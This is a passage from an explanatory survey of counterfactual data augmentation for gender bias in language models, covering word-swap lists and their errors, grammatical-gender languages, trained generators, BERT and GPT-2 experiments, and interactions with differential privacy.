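Any swapping rule depends on its list of pairs. Lu and colleagues' list has 124 pairs, including "manager" and "manageress". With that pair, "He is a manager" becomes "She is a manageress", so the swapped text almost never contains "She is a manager", and "manager" keeps its male associations. In an example from *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, the expanded list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues turns a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". That list also lacks "herself", so when Laura becomes Anthony, the text still describes him as "teaching herself" Python.

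Such errors can be common. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), plain swapping scored only 40% when one person checked the results for grammar, facts and context. Fixed lists are still used because they are predictable and take little computation. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies one to every response a model generates during training, where rewriting with a language model would take too much computation. The method also swaps "black" and "white", so it makes exceptions for phrases such as "White House", and it leaves names unchanged. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026) relies mainly on rules to swap genders in novels, because a language model's stray errors would be hard to spot among the intended changes.

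A list of pairs also allows for only two genders. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that this almost entirely ignores non-binary people. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) reviewed 176 papers on gender bias in language technology. Of the 126 papers in the first batch, 118 considered only men and women, as did 41 of the 50 in a later batch from 2020 and 2021.

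Devinney and colleagues also criticise the "Queen Elizabeth" argument for exempting names. They agree that calling the real queen "he" would be wrong, but point out that other people named Elizabeth may use "he" or "they". This objection applies even more strongly to the names intervention, which uses American records to assign a gender to 5,000 names, though many cultures don't have reliably gendered names.

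Singular "they" is hard to add to a list of word swaps because the verb has to change too ("he is" becomes "they are"). Better training data is still needed, though. *ProText* (2026) reports high rates of misgendering for people who use "they". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that language models tend to replace newer pronouns such as "ze" with "he" or "she", and attributes this to how rarely the newer pronouns appear in training text.

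### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, "the German engineer is very skilled" is "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" for a man and "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman. Four words change, so swapping only the noun produces an ungrammatical sentence. In Hebrew, verbs change too. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues devised a method for such languages in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019). A program works out the grammatical structure of the sentence and labels each word with its dictionary form and tags such as "feminine, singular". It then changes the gender tag of one noun, infers which other tags must change to match, and produces the right form of each word.

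The inference step assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tags m:

Pr(m) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words i and j. The factor ψ is high when the tags of two linked words agree, as those of an adjective and its noun should. The factor φ is higher when a word keeps its original tag, which discourages needless changes. Once the noun is changed to "ingeniera", the most probable tag sequence makes the article and adjectives feminine ("la", "alemana" and "experta") and leaves "es" and "muy" unchanged.

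The method produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun that the researchers had changed themselves. They then trained language models on augmented Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. Stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the gap in log-probability between the masculine and feminine phrases shrank from 3.7 to 2.0. Naive swapping left this gap about the same and made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" more probable than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

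The method can fail when two nouns describe the same person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may change "ingeniero" to the feminine but leave "escritor" masculine, because it doesn't detect that both words refer to the same man.

Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025), in *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, used a language model and human checkers instead of grammatical inference. They started with 1,513 Ukrainian sentences containing job titles, of which 83% were masculine and 3.8% feminine. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each sentence with the genders swapped, and sixteen native speakers reviewed the results. The reviewers accepted 58.5%, corrected 37.6% and rejected the rest as too complex or ambiguous. The errors included feminine job titles that don't exist and adjectives or verbs that no longer agreed.

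The two researchers then used the corrected sentences as extra training data for a program that finds names and job titles in text. The share of feminine job titles it found rose from 69% to 80%, but the share of masculine ones fell from 64% to 59%. The overall score for job titles improved only slightly on a combined test set and fell on the original test set, which was mostly masculine.

### Replacing the list with a trained generator

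Ewoenam Tokpo and Toon Calders of the University of Antwerp tried to correct the errors that word lists cause in English text. Their 2023 system, described in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, starts from swaps made with the list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues. One language model flags words that look out of place, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy", and another replaces them. A classifier discards any text whose gender has not changed. Tokpo and Calders then trained a generator on pairs of original and corrected texts, with a penalty for output that keeps the original gender. The generator can handle words missing from the list, including names and "herself".

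They tested it on professional biographies and online comments, with training data deliberately skewed by gender. In the table, perplexity measures how unnatural the text is, as scored by another language model. The bias figure is the difference between men and women in the share of positive cases, such as toxic comments, that a classifier correctly identifies. Lower is better for both.

| | Perplexity, biographies | Perplexity, comments | Bias, biographies | Bias, comments |
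|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 56.6 | 100.8 | 0.105 | 0.940 |
| Word list with names | 59.8 | 109.5 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| Trained generator | 59.7 | 92.8 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

The clearest gain is in the fluency of the comments. Part of it may come from the generator correcting the writers' mistakes, since the generated text scores better than the original. On bias, the generator does as well as the word list for biographies but worse for comments.

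Tokpo and Calders (2024) then automated the word list too, in *FairFlow*. The user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he", and the system finds other gendered words and their partners in a corpus. The fully automatic version again produced more fluent biographies and comments than the word list did, but it left slightly more bias in the biographies (0.057 against 0.055) and clearly more in the comments (0.040 against 0.010). Keeping the handmade list and adding only error correction left the least bias in both, at 0.044 and 0.005. Error correction therefore seems to help more than the automatic list.

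A generator can also change things that have nothing to do with gender. In one biography from the 2023 paper, Amy has bachelor's degrees in science and nursing. The word list changes "Amy" to "Frank" and "Bachelor of Science" to "Spinster of Science". The generator restores "Bachelor of Science", but it also changes the nursing degree to a master's.

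## Does the method work on larger pretrained language models?

The coreference systems and the language model of 2018 learned their tasks from one or two million words. Developers now usually start with a model pretrained on a much larger general corpus, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a particular job. They can swap the genders in the whole corpus and pretrain a new model from scratch, pretrain an existing model further on swapped text, or swap only the fine-tuning data. The last two options require far less computation, but the swapped text then has to undo associations that the model learned from much more text.

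Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) has reduced bias at all three points, though less reliably than the 2018 results might suggest.

### Swapped text in pretraining

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by predicting words hidden from it. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) swapped gendered words in English Wikipedia and pretrained BERT Large from scratch on both the original and swapped sentences. BERT Large has 334 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also trained the public version of BERT further with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step and is normally used to reduce overfitting.

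They measured bias on four tasks. For coreference, they correlated how readily a system links "she" to an occupation with the share of women in that occupation. For sentence similarity, they compared "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and with "A woman is walking", and correlated the difference in similarity with the same employment figures. The third task was guessing people's professions from their online biographies. The fourth was filling the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied [blank] at college", scored by the average number of words per template that the model suggests significantly more often for one gender.

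| Bias measure (0 means none) | Public BERT | More dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Blanks, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Blanks, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

CDA worked best on tests that used the same kinds of gendered words it swaps. It barely helped with first names, which were not on the word list, and it did not help with biographies, though Webster and colleagues caution that the biography dataset has wrong labels. Dropout needs no word list and did much better on names, but it lowered coreference F1 from 93 to 88, while CDA lowered it only to 92.

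In another experiment, Webster and colleagues swapped only first names beginning with A to M and then tested names from N to Z. When the replacement names had a random gender, the score for the untouched names fell from 2.5 to 2.0. They suggest that CDA weakens links to a general concept of gender, not only to individual words. But replacing each name with one of the opposite gender, which should balance the text better, lowered the score only to 2.3. For the A–M names, same-gender replacements worked about as well as opposite-gender ones (2.5 and 2.6, down from 3.9). Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from something other than gender balance, such as names appearing in more varied contexts.

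The benefit of pretraining with gender-swapped text can persist through later training on ordinary text. When Webster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for sentence similarity, gender associations grew as the model learned the task, but they stayed weaker in the CDA version than in the public version. Extra pretraining on the swapped sentences alone changed the bias scores more, but it sometimes reversed the correlation between gender and profession.

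These figures come from individual pretrained models, so chance differences between pretraining runs could explain part of the gap. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured this variation by pretraining the smaller BERT Base 25 times with different random starting weights and data orders. The coreference correlation varied from about 0.1 to 0.7, a much larger difference than the drop from 0.37 to 0.25 that Webster and colleagues reported for BERT Large.

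After the original two million training steps, Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on swapped text. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, while accuracy hardly changed (from 62.6% to 62.3%). The fall in correlation was statistically significant in a test that allowed for chance variation in both the 25 models and the 60 occupations (p = 0.001).

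They also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on swapped text. The correlation was lower still, at 0.192, but the further reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). If they had allowed for chance only in the models and not in the choice of occupations, the p-value would have been 0.005, and the reduction would have appeared significant. Going by these averages, 2.5% more training achieved about 70% of the reduction that pretraining from scratch did.

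### Other methods, and disagreement between tests

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared CDA with four other methods on BERT, GPT-2 and two more models. GPT-2 is a 2019 OpenAI model that predicts text one word at a time. CDA here meant extra pretraining on swapped Wikipedia sentences. The alternatives were:

- dropout, as above;
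- INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender in a model's internal representations and removes the information that the classifier used;
- Self-Debias, which prompts a model to produce discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt made likelier;
- SentenceDebias, which extends word embedding debiasing (WED) to whole sentences.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain sentences in stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions. The score is the percentage of cases in which a model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. The table gives the results for gender.

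| Treatment | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.3 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 |
| CDA | 59.6 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 57.6 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 57.3 | 51.2 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 52.3 | 60.8 | 56.1 | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 |

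CDA comes fourth or last of the five in every bias column. Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it improved scores most consistently across gender, race and religion; they did not rank CDA overall. CDA also raised GPT-2's perplexity by 17%. SentenceDebias more than doubled it, a smaller increase than Lu and colleagues found when they applied WED to their language model. After fine-tuning on standard language tasks, the CDA models did about as well as the untreated ones, or slightly better.

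Meade and colleagues had doubts about the tests. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 50, so a treatment can improve the score just by making the model worse. CrowS-Pairs is also small, with only 105 examples on religion. A third test, SEAT, measures associations in a model's internal representations. By that measure, CDA increased gender bias in both models. But SEAT showed no significant bias in untreated GPT-2, which made Meade and colleagues question the test's reliability.

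Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argue in *Choose Your Lenses* that such tests measure different things under one name. Some compare how well a system performs a task for men and for women. Others, including StereoSet and aggregate occupation bias (AOB), compare a model's outputs without reference to a correct answer. Tests such as SEAT examine only a model's internal representations, and the connection between their results and any harm is the least clear. For example, if a hiring program overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, the harm is obvious, but it is hard to say what harm, if any, follows when a model represents women's names as closer to "family" than to "career".

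The gender balance of the test data can reverse a result. Orgad and Belinkov trained a model to predict occupations from biographies, then correlated the gender gap in its precision with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was +0.71 on the original test set. For the same model, it was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the version, on test sets with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

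An experiment presented at an AAAI 2026 workshop produced similarly conflicting results. The researchers had a language model generate text over three rounds, each building on the last. Adding gender-swapped variants reduced bias on a later task by 91% on average, but bias scores based on embeddings rose.

### Differential privacy and bias

Datta and Mardziel, by then at TruEra, returned to CDA with researchers from Stanford and Princeton. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training that protects privacy makes a language model more biased, and whether CDA can counteract this.

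Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record in the training data can change the probability of any outcome by more than a fixed amount. For a training procedure M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, it requires

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

for every set of possible results T. The number δ is a small extra allowance. A lower ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 3 one record can multiply a probability by at most about 20 (leaving δ aside), while at ε = 20 the limit is about 485 million, which is a very weak formal guarantee.

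Each training example produces a gradient, a list of adjustments that would reduce the model's error on that example. Private training clips the gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a maximum length, and then adds random noise.

Clipping affects unusual text more. A model that has mostly seen "he" near "engineer" will make a larger error on a sentence about a female engineer, so that sentence tends to have a longer gradient. Srivastava and colleagues set the maximum length at 0.1. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sentence about a male engineer has a gradient of length 0.2 and one about a female engineer has a gradient of length 0.5. Clipping reduces both to 0.1, keeping half of the first and a fifth of the second, so the larger error no longer produces a larger correction. The noise makes this worse because it more easily obscures patterns that appear in few examples.

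The researchers checked this explanation by comparing text with many female words to text with many male words. The text with more female words had larger gradients, and private training widened the gap. This supports the explanation only indirectly, since text about women can be entirely stereotypical.

Most of the experiments used DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles than the one used in 2018. They then gave it prompts that differed only in a gendered word, such as "The man should work as a" and "The woman should work as a", and scored the toxicity of the completions with an automatic classifier.

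| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0739 | 0.0917 | 0.0178 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 0.0189 | 0.0350 | 0.0161 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 3 | 0.0681 | 0.1197 | 0.0516 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 10 | 0.0521 | 0.1309 | 0.0788 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 20 | 0.0805 | 0.1673 | 0.0868 |

The gap was three to five times as large after private fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia made the completions much less toxic for both genders, whereas private fine-tuning made those about women more toxic than before. But the gap grew as the privacy protection weakened, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Srivastava and colleagues report that bias generally declined at higher ε (weaker privacy) across their six measures, with occasional spikes that they attribute to randomness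 in training.

Their smaller test of racial and religious stereotypes does follow the expected order. The model favoured the stereotyped sentence in 60.2% of cases before fine-tuning and 57.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it did so in 60.1% of cases at ε = 3, 58.4% at ε = 10 and 58.2% at ε = 20. In this test, private training mainly limited the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning brought, and did not make the model more biased than it was originally.

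The researchers then applied CDA with a list of 124 word pairs, which still matched "manager" with "manageress". In theory, this should help because swapping makes non-stereotypical sentences more common, so the model predicts them better and clipping removes less of their signal. They augmented 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data and measured how much bias privacy added at each level. The correlations between the share augmented and the added bias were:

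| Bias measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Numbers of male and female words | −0.97 |
| Occupation words | −0.73 |
| Toxicity | −0.71 |
| Sentiment | −0.28 |

All four correlations are negative, as Srivastava and colleagues expected, but each is based on only five levels of augmentation. With so few points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the first is. The correlations also don't measure how much bias CDA removed, but a separate run at ε = 50 gives some idea. The average toxicity difference was 0.027 without privacy, 0.098 with privacy, and 0.065 with privacy and CDA, so CDA offset a little under half of the increase.

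Private training also raised perplexity from about 20 to between 30 and 35, and the models sometimes produced nonsense in longer passages. Poorer language alone probably doesn't explain the extra bias, because the CDA models had similar perplexity but less bias. Srivastava and colleagues say they could not study models with 100 billion parameters or more, or test how CDA interacts with other methods developers use to prevent offensive output.

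Combining the two methods may also weaken the privacy guarantee, because a swapped sentence contains nearly the same private information as the original. If the guarantee applies to each sentence as a separate record, ε = 3 per record becomes ε = 6 for the pair.

### Fine-tuning newer models

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (December 2025) tested larger and more recent models: Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion. The researchers, mostly at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, started with 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, news and Wikipedia. They filtered out strongly worded stereotypes and swapped genders in some of the remaining sentences. In one version they used plain swapping, and in the other a language model chose the replacement words and checked the results.

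Cleaner data did not consistently produce less biased models. The researchers could see this because they also fine-tuned each model on the original text, a control that many earlier studies left out. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. RedditBias and BBQ are two other bias tests, and an ideal score is 0 on both. The last two rows give the female share of the gendered words the model produced when it completed sentences such as "The nurse is a".

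| Measure | Untreated | Original text | Plain swapping | Checked swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| BBQ | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50% is ideal) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| Female words, typically male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Female words, typically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |

Both swapped versions did better than the untreated model on the first three tests, but fine-tuning on the original text did better still on all three, so the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. On a fourth test, which measured hurtful completions, the swapped data had a very slight advantage.

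In the occupation test, checked swapping brought typically male jobs close to an even gender split, but typically female jobs became slightly more female than in the untreated model. This is probably because the swapping went mostly one way. The original text had about 592,000 male words and 235,000 female ones, so the researchers replaced male words with female ones to even out the totals. This put more women in sentences about engineers, but also in sentences about nurses. Lu and colleagues' method adds a swapped copy of everything, so it would also have put more men in sentences about nurses. The results therefore test one-way swapping combined with filtering, and are weaker evidence about CDA in its original form.

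The researchers say the fine-tuning set, which had only 18.7 million tokens, may also have been too small to override what a large model learned in pretraining.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage that CDA can do to a model's language ability. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words in a sentence, then has an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the sentence with more context. It discards the 30% of rewrites whose meaning is most uncertain to the smaller model being trained. The researchers tested five models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters.

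The language score in the table is the percentage of cases in which a model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one.

| Model | Treatment | StereoSet (50 is ideal) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| | CDA | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2 | none | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
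| | CDA | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA's main benefit is that it avoided most of the loss in language ability that plain CDA caused. Its advantage on bias is small. Parihar and colleagues write that it beats plain CDA on all these measures, but plain CDA scored slightly closer to 50 for GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs. The two methods performed about equally well in tests of bias on practical tasks, except that Context-CDA did better on sentence similarity with BERT.

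Parihar and colleagues found that plain CDA lowered GPT-2's StereoSet score from 63.2 to 57.3, whereas Meade and colleagues found that it raised the score from 62.7 to 64.0. The results might differ because Parihar and colleagues used news commentary instead of Wikipedia, or because they trained for dozens of passes through the data. They compared their method with untreated models and with plain CDA, but not with models fine-tuned on unswapped text, so some of the reduction in bias may again come from fine-tuning alone.
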